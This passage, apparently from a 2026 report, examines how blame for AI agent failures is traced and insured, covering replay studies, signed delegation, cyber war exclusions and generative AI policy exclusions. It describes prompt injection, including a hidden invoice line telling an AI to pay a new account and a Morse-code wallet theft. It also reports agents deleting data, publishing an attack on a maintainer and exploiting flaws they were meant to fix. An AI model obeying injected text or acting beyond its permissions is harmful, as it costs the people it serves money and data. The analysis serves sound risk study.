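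Most of these methods also only reason about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Canale and Soulis tested it, using simulated office work such as issuing refunds. They restored the system to the moment before a chosen step, replaced the agent's action and let the same agent continue from there, five times. To allow for luck, they subtracted the success rate of five runs that repeated the original action. Across 62 failures, the changes proposed by the best of 13 models raised the success rate by an average of 51.3 percentage points. For five of the failures, no model proposed a change that worked.

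A successful repair doesn't show which agent caused the failure. If one agent misreads a price and a second could have caught the error, changing the second agent's action may prevent the failure, but most people would blame the first. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that their score rewards an effective intervention, even one that doesn't correct the original cause.

Replaying a run exactly is also difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test system whose tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state and continued it using a fixed script and no model. When tools failed 5 percent of the time, 9 of the 24 restored runs diverged from the original, and at 20 percent, 20 did. The saved state had left out the system's place in its random number sequence, which determined when a tool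 would fail.

Five copies restored from the same saved state always agreed with one another, so an investigator who checked the replay only by repeating it would have seen the same wrong history every time. Saving the place in the sequence fixed the problem. In this experiment the final results never changed, so nobody knows how often such a fault would alter a verdict about blame.

Replaying the PocketOS deletion would require copies of PocketOS's files and Railway's systems as they were that Friday, and the same version of the model. No single company holds all three. Even with all of them, the model might act differently on the second run.

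### From an agent to a person

Attribution methods identify a component, such as the agent that searches the web. Because a component can't pay, someone still has to find the person or company behind it.

The agent that published an article attacking matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh in February 2026 shows how wide that gap can be. Everyone could see which account had published the article, but the account was in the agent's name, "MJ Rathbun". Shambaugh later wrote on his blog that the operator had contacted him anonymously, described the agent as a social experiment and denied having told it to write the article. The agent had run on models from several providers, so no one provider had seen everything it did. Shambaugh learned a good deal about how the agent worked, but he still didn't know whom he could sue.

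An agent identifier, a fixed label that accompanies everything an agent does, would help trace a failure only if it led to a verified name. A car's number plate works because an authority checks who registers the car and the driver can't easily get a new plate. On the open blockchain registries, anyone can register an agent and abandon the entry at almost no cost.

With signed delegation, a person or company signs a statement that a particular agent may do particular things for a limited time. Railway's token, by contrast, worked for anyone who held it, so Railway's systems treated the agent's request exactly like one from PocketOS's own scripts. If PocketOS had instead signed a delegation that named the Cursor agent and limited it to staging, Railway could have refused the command. If Railway had let the command through anyway, the record would have shown that it ignored the limit.

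Nian and colleagues point out that signed delegation covers only the moment of authorization. It can show that the wholesaler allowed its bookkeeping agent to delete duplicate invoices, but not whether the table the agent deleted was a duplicate.

A logged approval also doesn't necessarily show that the reviewer could have stopped the action. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) proposes recording whether they could, using four classes. In the strongest, the system holds the action until a person decides. In the weakest, the system is notified only after the action, so an entry marked "reviewed" doesn't show that anyone could have prevented it. The other two cover actions that another program controlled, with or without a firm check beforehand. The distinction is useful even though Wang works for a company that builds such a system and tested it on 96 traces that the company created.

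### Signed payment mandates

Delegation is most developed in payments. In the first version of Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, the user signs digital statements called mandates. A user who is present signs a cart mandate, which lists the exact goods, price and seller. If the agent will buy something later on its own, the user signs an intent mandate with limits, such as "ten boxes of till rolls, at most $80, by Friday". A third statement, the payment mandate, shows the bank or card network that an agent took part.

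Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an agent signs its requests to a shop's website, so the shop can check that Visa has approved the agent. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token that works only for one agent and within the limits the cardholder sets.

Suppose the wholesaler's agent buys an $8,000 oven that nobody wanted. If the wholesaler signed a cart mandate listing that oven, it will struggle to claim that the agent acted alone. If it instead signed an intent mandate for kitchen equipment under $500, the mandate and the purchase record together prove that the purchase exceeded the permission. A program can compare the two, so a bond would suit this kind of breach.

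An intent mandate is much less help if the agent stays within the limits but buys badly. The signature proves that somebody with the wholesaler's key agreed to the terms, but not that this person understood them, that the key hadn't been stolen, or that the agent looked for a good price. Visa's signature shows which approved agent visited the shop, but not whether the purchase was sensible.

### When somebody else gives the instructions

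A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material an agent reads, so that the agent mistakes it for a legitimate request. Suppose a supplier's invoice to a wholesaler contains a line in white text telling any AI system to send payment to a new account, and the wholesaler's bookkeeping agent obeys. The agent has a valid identifier and permission to pay suppliers, and it signs the payment correctly. The records show that the agent made the payment, but not who wrote the white text.

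The theft from Grok's wallet, which began with a message in Morse code, worked similarly. Bankrbot received its instruction from Grok's real account, so checking the sender's identity would not have stopped the transfer. Under the counterfactual test, the attacker's message, Grok's reply, the membership token and Bankrbot's failure to ask for confirmation were each decisive. The attacker is clearly the most to blame but usually the hardest to find, so the victim will seek compensation from the companies that ran the two bots.

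Whether either company was careless depends partly on whether its agent could tell data from instructions. The trace can help answer this only if it records where each piece of text came from. An investigator could then borrow a test that Pakhomov and Nijkamp call a provenance swap, which changes the stated source of a text but not its words. In an experiment they cite, models corrected a false statement 23 to 93 percentage points more often when researchers attributed it to a user, a tool or memory than when they presented it as the model's own thought.

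The investigator would first replay the forged-invoice run without the white text. If the agent then pays the right account, the injection was decisive. The investigator would then replay the run with the same sentence coming from the wholesaler, the agent's own customer. If the agent obeys the sentence as readily when it comes from an invoice as when it comes from the customer, the fault lies at least partly with the model or the harness, and the operator can't blame only the attacker.

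Other attacks wouldn't look like a violation. A dishonest shop could hide a sentence on its website to persuade agents to choose its overpriced till rolls. At $79, the purchase would fall within the wholesaler's $80 mandate, and every signature would be valid.

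## How has cyber insurance dealt with attacks whose author is uncertain?

The person who hides an instruction in an invoice is usually unknown, as are the people behind most ordinary computer attacks. Insurers have covered these ordinary attacks for more than two decades, mostly without identifying the attackers.

Suppose a criminal encrypts a wholesaler's files and demands a ransom. A typical cyber policy pays for data recovery, lost income, an investigation and notices to affected customers. The evidence for such a claim is in the wholesaler's own computers and accounts, so the insurer can pay without knowing who the criminal is.

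According to Reuters' *Binance's $6.3 bil. hack* (2026), whether a crime policy or a cyber policy applies can depend on whether an outsider stole credentials or an employee deliberately moved the assets. Beyond that, the culprit's identity matters mainly when the insurer suspects a government, because insurers have excluded war from their policies for centuries.

### Merck, Mondelez and the meaning of "hostile"

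On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread around the world through updates to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. It destroyed data, though it also demanded a ransom. The Record's *Mondelez and Zurich reach settlement in NotPetya cyberattack insurance suit* puts the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion.

The American drug company Merck used M.E.Doc in its Ukrainian office. NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's computers within ninety seconds and more than 40,000 in all. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under 26 "all risks" property policies, not cyber policies. These property policies expressly covered damage to data.

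Most of the insurers still contesting Merck's claim refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. Their consultant had concluded with high confidence that people working for Russia were very likely responsible for the attack. The two sides disputed this, but the trial court ruled for Merck in 2021 without needing to settle it, as the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey later noted.

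The appeal, *Merck & Co. v. Ace Am. Ins. Co* (2023), concerned the remaining insurers' share, about $699 million. They argued that "hostile" covers any government act that shows ill will. The judges answered that an insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies, that courts read exclusions narrowly, and that this exclusion required military action. It therefore didn't apply to an attack on a company that supplied accounting software to commercial customers, whether or not the Russian government was behind it.

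The New Jersey judges relied partly on older cases. During the Vietnam War, a military flare drifted onto a milk processing plant near Saigon and burned it down, and a court applied the war exclusion. In a 1922 case, two merchant ships sailing in a wartime convoy collided, but the court blamed bad navigation and held that the war-risk policy didn't cover the loss. The judges thought NotPetya's link to military action was weak, like the collision's link to the war.

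That comparison is open to challenge. Kennedys' *What is Hostile or Warlike?*, a law firm's critique of the trial ruling, describes NotPetya as an attack by Russia's military on Ukraine. On that view, NotPetya looks more like the flare, which also hit a business that wasn't the target. The appeal judges declined to say which cyberattacks the exclusion might cover, and the state's supreme court never ruled on it. Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim* (2024) reports that the parties settled on the eve of oral argument. This was six and a half years after the attack, and they didn't disclose the terms.

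Mondelez, the snack food company, lost more than 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops to NotPetya and claimed $100 million from Zurich, its insurer. Zurich relied on almost the same exclusion, and the dispute went to a jury in Illinois. *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close* (Wood, 2022) reported that the companies settled on the day the two-week trial was due to end, so that case produced no verdict either.

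Another clause in Merck's policies could matter more for AI agents. It covered income lost to a computer failure only if the failure resulted directly from "a malicious act directed at" the policyholder. An agent that deletes a database table by mistake commits no malicious act, so a company could prove which agent deleted the table and still recover none of its lost income under that clause.

### Lloyd's tries to write a rule for attribution

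Lloyd's of London is a marketplace where groups of investors, called syndicates, sell insurance. In August 2022, it told them to exclude certain state-backed attacks from stand-alone cyber policies starting or renewing from 31 March 2023. The exclusion had to cover at least attacks that seriously impair a state's ability to function or defend itself, and the policy had to set out how the parties would attribute an attack to a state.

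The Lloyd's Market Association (LMA), which represents the syndicates' managers, published model clauses in November 2021. Under LMA's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, the main factor in attributing an attack to a state is whether the government of the country where the affected computer is located blames another state. Until that government decides, the insurer may rely on a reasonable inference about who was responsible, and "during this period no loss shall be paid". If the government takes unreasonably long or says nothing, the insurer has to prove attribution with other evidence.

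The waiting rule could be costly for a policyholder, which has to pay investigators and restore its systems in the first days after an attack. The American and British governments publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, more than seven months after it happened. A company smaller than Merck might not have survived that long without a payout.

The LMA replaced these clauses in January 2023. Its *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* drops the rule against paying. The insurer and the policyholder consider whatever "objectively reasonable evidence" they have, which may include the host government's view, and the insurer still has the burden of proof. The LMA's *Cyber War & Cyber Operation Clauses Updated* (2023) also announced a "B" version of each clause that omits attribution. Syndicates can use these versions only with Lloyd's agreement.

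| Model clause | Host government blames a state | Host government is silent | Governments disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, No. 4 | Main factor, but not the only one | Insurer can withhold payment for a time, then must prove attribution | No rule |
| 2023, version A | One possible piece of evidence | Insurer must prove attribution with other evidence | No rule |
| 2023, version B | No rule | No rule | No rule |

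Governments could realistically disagree about who launched an attack. NotPetya reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it infected the oil company Rosneft. The 2021 clause gives most weight to the opinion of the government of the country where the infected computer is located, so a company with infected computers in New Jersey and Moscow could face two different answers about who was responsible for the same attack.

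Attributing an attack to a state also doesn't always settle whether the loss is covered. If Merck's policies had contained LMA's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1*, the widest of the 2023 clauses, proof that Russia was responsible would have excluded the whole loss. Under No. 4, the insurers would also have had to show that the attack did major harm to a state's essential services or security. Even then, computers outside the harmed state would normally have stayed covered, so Merck could have lost its claim for Ukraine and kept the rest. But No. 4 also excludes attacks carried out "as part of a war", wherever the computers are. There had been fighting in eastern Ukraine since 2014, so the insurers would probably have argued that NotPetya was part of that war.

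### The Binance theft

On about 29 October 2026, hackers stole more than $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The FBI took only two days to announce that North Korea "was responsible" (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*).

Futurism's November 2026 account of Binance's investigation describes months of preparation for the hack, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026), the security executive Ori Segal says the tool belonged to Binance and none of the other steps needed AI.

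Sellers (2026) reports in *Binance's US$6.3bn hack began with a fake job offer* that the exchange had no cyber cover. Binance did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about its insurance just after the theft, so it is unclear whether it had any other relevant policy. Binance (2026) said it had set aside more than $6.34 billion of its own money and had replaced 90 percent of the stolen assets by 31 October. The money came from an emergency fund for users, part of a reserve for futures trading, and its treasury.

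An ordinary cyber policy might have made little difference, because such policies generally exclude the loss or transfer of funds. Reuters adds that most standard crime policies don't cover cryptocurrency. An exchange can buy special cover, but the insurer will check whether it followed the required procedures for keys, wallets and transaction approvals. That check is harder if an AI tool was hijacked, because the log of a tool that had permission to act may look like a trusted employee's even though an outsider was in control.

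If an exchange did have special cover, the FBI's statement could be decisive under exclusion No. 1. The insurer would have a harder time under No. 4, because it would need to show major harm to a state. Binance stopped withdrawals for more than two days, but *Binance Restarts Withdrawals as Questions Linger on Record Hack* (Barkley and Haidar, 2026) describes the effect on the wider market as relatively contained. In addition, the FBI's opinion would count as the host government's only for computers in the United States.

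AsiaOne's *Binance $8 billion heist to prompt closer scrutiny by insurers* (2026) reports that insurers are expected to examine crypto companies' security more closely when policies come up for renewal, but not to withdraw from the sector. They therefore don't seem to consider such thefts uninsurable.

### CrowdStrike: a known cause and mostly uninsured losses

In May 2024, Lloyd's acknowledged in *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024) that states aren't the only source of losses that hit many policyholders at once. Two months later, a security company caused losses of this kind.

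On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its security software. The software tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but it had already disabled about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Many of them needed repair by hand. CrowdStrike admitted the error and published a technical explanation, so nobody had to investigate who was responsible.

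Parametrix, a company that monitors and insures cloud outages, estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. It expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 percent of that, or $540 million to $1.08 billion, because large companies had high deductibles and low policy limits compared with their losses. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated worldwide losses under stand-alone cyber policies at $400 million to $1.5 billion.

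Waiting periods reduced the payouts further. Cover for lost income often begins only after a system has been down for eight to twelve hours. If a chain of shops loses $10,000 an hour for ten hours, a policy with an eight-hour waiting period covers only the last two hours, or $20,000 of the $100,000 loss. If the policy also has a $25,000 deductible, the chain gets nothing. Some policies cover the loss from the first hour once the waiting period has passed, which would raise the payout to $75,000 after the deductible. Cover for a supplier's accidental failure, as opposed to an attack, was also often optional or had a lower limit.

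Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024 over about 7,000 cancelled flights and losses it put at $500 million. CrowdStrike blamed Delta's own systems for the slow recovery, and its lawyers said the contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions. In May 2025 a judge allowed Delta to pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, along with part of its fraud claim, but did not decide whether CrowdStrike had been grossly negligent. If Delta proves gross negligence, it may be able to recover more than the cap.

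Insurers limit this kind of cover because the losses are correlated, meaning that they strike many policyholders at once through a shared cause. Suppose an insurer has n customers, and each has a chance p of losing L in a given year. The expected total is n × p × L whether or not the losses are correlated, but the typical deviation from it (the standard deviation) is very different:

independent losses: L × √(n × p × (1 − p))

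one shared cause: n × L × √(p × (1 − p))

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $100,000 in a given year. It expects to pay $10 million a year whether the losses are independent or all depend on one supplier. If they are independent, the standard deviation is about $1 million, so $13 million is enough in almost every year. If they all depend on one supplier, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. Identifying the supplier that failed reduces the insurer's loss only if the supplier can reimburse it, which a contractual cap or a shortage of money may prevent.

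Insurers comfortably covered their share of the losses from the CrowdStrike outage, partly because customers bore most of the total. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, put worldwide cyber premiums at about $15 billion in 2024, ten times CyberCube's highest estimate of the insured losses. A faulty update to a language model used by thousands of agents could divide losses between insurers and customers in the same way.

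### Paying on a reading

Some insurers avoid the question of fault by paying on a measured event, an arrangement known as parametric insurance. The policy names a measurement, such as how long a particular cloud service is down, and a payment for each hour:

payout = hourly rate × (hours down − waiting hours), up to a limit

If the rate is $5,000 an hour and the waiting period is three hours, the insurer pays $30,000 for a nine-hour outage. An independent monitor records the downtime, so the customer doesn't have to show whether an attacker, a careless engineer or an AI agent caused it. The customer also mostly avoids arguing over the size of the loss, although the insurer may ask it to confirm that it lost something.

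Parametric insurance resembles a bond with a fixed payout, except that the insurer pays without proof of a broken promise. The insurance needs a measurement that neither side can manipulate. A cloud provider's downtime is suitable because outsiders can test the service continuously. Downtime in the wholesaler's private database is less suitable because the wholesaler could switch the database off.

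Losses are still correlated, because one outage can trigger every policy tied to the same cloud service. In late 2023 the reinsurer Hannover Re passed some of this risk to investors through a bond called Cumulus Re. The investors lose money if a cloud outage meets the agreed conditions. The bond was for $13.75 million, a tiny fraction of the CrowdStrike losses.

The reading can also fail to match the damage. In July 2024, many airline and hospital computers crashed while the cloud services they used kept running, so a policy that paid only for measured cloud downtime would probably have paid nothing for those crashes. The same gap exists when an agent pays a forged invoice, because the payment system has no downtime to measure.

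## Which agent failures do insurance policies cover in 2026, and which do they exclude?

Most cyber insurance policies pay only after a security event, such as a hacker breaking in or an employee stealing data. They may not cover an agent that deletes the wrong table, because the agent usually gets in with a password its owner gave it. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a company that gives an agent permission to enter its network and fix security flaws. The agent instead exploits one of the flaws, moves through the company's systems and exposes confidential data, with no hacker involved.

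QBE's head of cyber, Serene Davis, told Reuters that AI is "a risk amplifier" and that cyber policies still cover losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Some insurers may not count a costly decision by an agent working as designed as a cyber event. This is consistent with Davis's statement, which applied only to losses involving a conventional incident. Beazley said that companies want AI risks included in broad cyber policies and that it is developing new cover. An executive at MSIG expects insurers to keep reviewing their policy wording.

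Until recently, most policies neither mentioned nor excluded AI, so any cover they gave for it was what is known as silent cover. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this to the period when ordinary property policies silently covered hacking, as Merck's did when NotPetya struck. Insurers then excluded cyber losses from those policies and sold separate cyber insurance, and they are now doing the same with AI, but faster.

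### The wording of the exclusions

General liability insurance covers a business that injures people or damages their property. It also covers "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some copyright claims. Most American insurers base these policies on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, which PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reprints in full.

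The insurer Berkley wrote a broader exclusion, which it calls "absolute", for other kinds of liability policy. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes another from an actual policy but doesn't name the insurer.

| Exclusion | Type of policy | What it removes | Required link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, personal and advertising injury | "Arising out of" generative AI |
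| ISO CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only | The same |
| ISO CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage | The same |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors', professional and fiduciary liability | Any claim | "Based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" AI |
| Exclusion quoted by Haynes Boone | Not named | Claims, damages and defence costs | "In any way involving" the policyholder's use of generative AI |

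ISO defines generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses, including code. That clearly includes the language model inside an agent. The ISO forms don't specify whose AI they apply to, so an insurer could try to apply them when only a supplier used the AI.

Berkley's definition is broader and includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, according to Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* (2026). A spam filter would arguably qualify. The exclusion also applies to claims over what a company has said about AI, breaches of AI laws, and demands that the company investigate AI risks, according to Policyholder Pulse.

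### When AI is one cause among several

Suppose the kitchen wholesaler's agent drafts installation instructions for an oven and gets the gas pressure wrong. The fitter doesn't notice, and a fire does $50,000 of damage to the café. A general liability policy would normally cover the wholesaler's liability. But if the policy includes the CG 40 47 exclusion, the insurer can argue that the damage arose out of generative AI and refuse to pay any of it. Even if a court found the agent only 10 percent to blame, the exclusion has no provision for paying the other $45,000.

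*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives a similar example of a builder who uses AI for a single estimate. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply, however small a part AI played in the job. The insurance broker Gallagher also warns in *What construction companies should know* that the wording may apply when AI is only one contributing factor.

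Policyholders have some good arguments against these exclusions. Jones Day points out that courts read exclusions narrowly and in favour of coverage, which is how Merck won. ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands* adds that an insurer may have to defend a whole lawsuit if only some of the allegations involve AI. The café could make coverage more likely by suing over the fitter's careless work and leaving the agent out of its complaint. The forms are less than a year old, so courts have had little chance to interpret them.

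These exclusions can make good records a disadvantage for the policyholder. The café could use the execution trace to prove that the agent wrote the wrong pressure, and the insurer could use the same entry to refuse cover. Since an insurer must prove that an exclusion applies, a wholesaler that never logged its agent's work might have a better chance of being paid than one that logged everything.

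### How many policies contain an exclusion?

Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in state filings up to 31 July 2026. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that 2,369 of these were already in force, and that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed by April to use the ISO forms or their own versions.

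That headline overstates the evidence, because the records count filings with state regulators rather than policies. An insurer that files one form in 40 states presumably creates 40 records, and it may attach the form to every policy or to none. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' association Big “I”, describes filing as a way for insurers to keep the option of using an exclusion later. About 40 percent of the generative AI exclusions filed early in the year were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay after a loss has used up an ordinary policy's limit. Regulators had rejected fewer than 1 percent, usually because they were too broad or their definitions were vague.

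Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) suggests that insurers' actual use of AI exclusions won't become clear until policies come up for renewal. In October, the chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

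Sources disagree about whether cyber insurers are excluding AI. Claims Journal reports that they are mostly clarifying how existing wording applies to AI rather than excluding it, and *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, by the law firm Fenwick, calls cyber policies the most stable source of AI cover for now. But *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (Jeziorski, 2026) describes sweeping exclusions for "autonomous decision-making systems" in recent renewals, including renewals of cyber policies. The first two accounts are more persuasive, because Jeziorski works for a broker that would benefit from selling replacement cover and the article names no insurer.

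### Policies written for AI

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. In the 461 pairings where insurers had taken some visible position, they claimed to cover the threat in 53 percent, were silent in 28 percent and excluded it in 20 percent. The paper treats the 53 percent as an upper limit on the cover that contracts would provide, because it relies mainly on marketing pages.

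| Product | What triggers payment | Highest advertised limit | What the evidence must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure | A model misses an agreed performance target | €15 million, through Mosaic | The measured score |
| Armilla | A legal claim over an AI error | $25 million | The claim and the AI's part in it |
| AIUC | A legal claim over an agent's failure | $50 million | An audit beforehand, then the claim and the agent's part in it |
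| Testudo | A legal claim over an AI error | Not listed | The claim and the AI's part in it |
| HSB | Injury, property damage or advertising injury from AI | Not listed | The injury and the AI's part in it |
| Harbor | Losses from agents that it monitors | Not listed | A record of what each agent did |

The reinsurer Munich Re has sold aiSure since 2018. The insurance pays if an AI company's model falls short of the performance the company promised its customers. In one early example, the company TWAICE guaranteed the accuracy of its estimates of electric car battery health (Carrier Management, 2022). Since February 2026 the insurer Mosaic has offered a version with a limit of 15 million euros or dollars (Mixides, 2026, *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*). Mosaic's head of AI underwriting told The Royal Gazette that each policy has its own threshold, based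 on the model and on what the AI company promised.

The trigger for a payout can be a judgment instead of a simple number. In an example on its website, Munich Re insures a bank that values houses with AI, and pays if the model makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. Somebody would have to judge what a human valuer would have done.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched publicly in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that it combines insurance with audits and certification, using AIUC-1, its own risk and safety framework for agents. Its liability cover depends on an audit against that standard. An audit can show that the operator had sensible controls when the auditor visited, but the operator would still need an execution trace to show what the agent did on the day it deleted the table.

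Armilla, AIUC and Testudo are mainly agencies, which design and sell policies while established insurers carry the risk. Testudo began in January 2026 and sells to medium-sized companies. Armilla also sells a warranty that AI vendors can offer their customers. Leung and colleagues counted how many of the 55 threats each company claims to cover in its public material: 44 for AIUC, 30 for Armilla, 22 for Testudo and 12 for aiSure.

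HSB, a Munich Re company, launched a policy for small businesses in March 2026. AgentInsured's *AI Liability Insurance Market Map 2026* lists its covered harms as bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury, the same harms that CG 40 47 excludes. AgentInsured is an anonymous vendor website, so this is a weak source. If the description is right, it is hard to reconcile with Rosanes's report in August that no state-approved policy had replaced the lost cover.

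In Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), Harbor says it plans to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions before they happen and back the remaining risk with its own money. This resembles an operator's bond, except that the monitoring company puts up the money. Harbor raised $10 million in October 2026, less than half the maximum payout on one Armilla policy.

### A measured drop in performance or a legal claim

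To set a performance guarantee, Munich Re first estimates how much a model's score varies, as Emerj's *Creating Insurance Policies for AI Applications with Munich Re's Michael Berger* explains. Suppose the bookkeeping agent classifies 99 percent of invoices correctly, and an auditor checks 1,000 of them each month. Chance alone will move the monthly score, with a standard deviation of

√(0.99 × 0.01 / 1,000) ≈ 0.3 percentage points.

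If the operator guaranteed 99 percent, the agent would miss the target in about 40 months out of 100 without getting any worse. If the operator guaranteed 98.4 percent, that would fall to about 3 months out of 100.

If a new version of the model reduces accuracy to 97 percent, the insurer pays without anyone suing or proving carelessness. Each error may cost a customer only a few dollars, so most would never reach a court. Munich Re describes this kind of insurance as suited to frequent, small losses.

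The guarantee is much less useful for a rare disaster. If the deletion of the customer table counts as one more error among 1,000 checked tasks, the score falls by only 0.1 percentage points. The agent probably still meets its target, and the wholesaler gets nothing for its $20,000 loss. To cover such a loss, the guarantee would have to treat unauthorised deletions as a separate measure with a target of zero.

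A liability policy can cover a single disaster, but a claim requires much the same evidence as a lawsuit. Performance guarantees and policies that pay for measured downtime avoid most of that dispute over evidence. But under a performance guarantee, an operator that chose which invoices to check could hide a decline in the agent's performance by choosing easy ones, or fake a decline by choosing hard ones.

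### The deleted table, policy by policy

Several policies could apply to the wholesaler's $20,000 loss, and most of them belong to the operator.

| Policy | Who holds it | Case for payment | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Wholesaler | Covers data recovery and lost income | The agent had permission to use the database |
| Professional liability | Operator | Covers errors in a technology service | An AI exclusion, or the contract's cap on liability |
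| General liability | Operator | Covers property damage | Standard forms don't treat data as physical property |
| AI liability | Operator | Expressly covers agents' errors | The contract's cap on liability |
| Performance guarantee | Operator | Covers a drop in accuracy | One deletion barely changes the score |

The cyber claim may depend on what the wholesaler authorised the agent to do. The insurer can argue that there was no unauthorised access because the wholesaler itself connected the agent to the database. The wholesaler can reply that it authorised the agent only to remove duplicate invoices. If the policy also covers accidental system failures, the wholesaler has a second argument that doesn't depend on permission, although a waiting period could reduce the payment for lost income.

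Professional liability insurance is the best fit for the operator. Fenwick explains that cover usually depends on the type of legal claim rather than the technology, and that these policies may cover a claim for defective software. Some insurers now decline to cover AI outputs, while others expressly include certain AI risks. Berkley's exclusion would remove all cover for the claim.

A liability policy pays only what the operator owes. If the contract caps that at $1,200, the amount is probably less than the operator's deductible, so even an AI liability policy with a $50 million limit would probably pay nothing. The wholesaler's best chance of recovering most of the $20,000 is therefore its own cyber policy, if its wording covers the loss, even though that policy may not mention agents.

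The general liability policy is unlikely to help the café either. A late oven injures nobody and damages no property, so the insurer can deny the claim without relying on CG 40 47, the generative AI exclusion.

The outcome would be different if the agent had paid the wrong supplier. Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, a buyers' guide from the insurer's European arm, notes that many crime policies don't cover pure error, so the wholesaler may have no claim if the agent just chose the wrong account. If a criminal hid an instruction in the invoice, a crime policy might cover the loss, but the insurer could dispute whether this counts as "computer fraud" and apply a lower limit. The wholesaler doesn't need to identify the criminal, but it does need evidence that there was one, so it should keep the original invoice.

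### What insurers know about losses

There is little public evidence on AI insurance claims. In a 2026 survey by Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already suffered losses linked to AI. A professional with hundreds of clients could answer yes if only one had a loss, so the survey doesn't show what share of clients had losses.

Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that supplies evidence to insurers, studied 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that in 329 of them (92 percent), no standard cyber control would plausibly have stopped or substantially reduced the harm. Multi-factor login, for example, can confirm who is using an account but not whether an authorised agent's decision is sensible. In the other 28 incidents, standard controls would have helped partly.

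The 92 percent figure partly reflects the kinds of incidents counted, which included invented legal citations and other harmful outputs that login checks aren't meant to prevent. The incidents also came from public databases, so they aren't a representative sample of insured losses. Even so, a cyber insurer probably can't price coverage for an agent well by asking about passwords and software updates.

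AIUC's 2026 report, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, had co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI and the insurance industry. According to Rosanes's summary, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, the report found that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to agents may lie in conventional policies not designed for agents. It also describes a hypothetical severe event with about $100 billion in direct losses. Critics quoted in the summary point out that AIUC benefits if companies buy specialist cover.

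### Pricing without a history of claims

The basic price of insurance is the chance of a claim multiplied by its average size. Suppose an insurer covers 300 operators for a year, any claim would average $200,000, and nobody claims. If each operator's chance of a claim were 1 percent, a year without claims would still happen about 5 percent of the time:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05.

The insurer therefore can't confidently rule out a risk of nearly 1 percent, which would require a basic premium of about $2,000. But the true risk might be 0.01 percent, and then $20 would be enough. Careful operators may go without cover if the premium is $2,000, while the insurer may lose a lot of money if it charges $20. It can reduce its risk by setting low limits or excluding agents altogether.

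The calculation also assumes that the 300 operators fail independently. If they all use the same model, their losses may be correlated, and a year with few or no losses is weak evidence about the chance of a fault that would hit them all. Operators also change models often, so last year's record may describe models they no longer use. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers the combined losses of many insurers when one model provider fails.

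Performance insurance partly avoids the shortage of data because the insurer can test a model thousands of times before selling the policy. It can't test as easily for rare accidents in a customer's live systems. The actuary Li, writing about OpenClaw's deletion of a Meta director's emails in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, says a thin audit trail and unpredictable behaviour make such risks hard to price.

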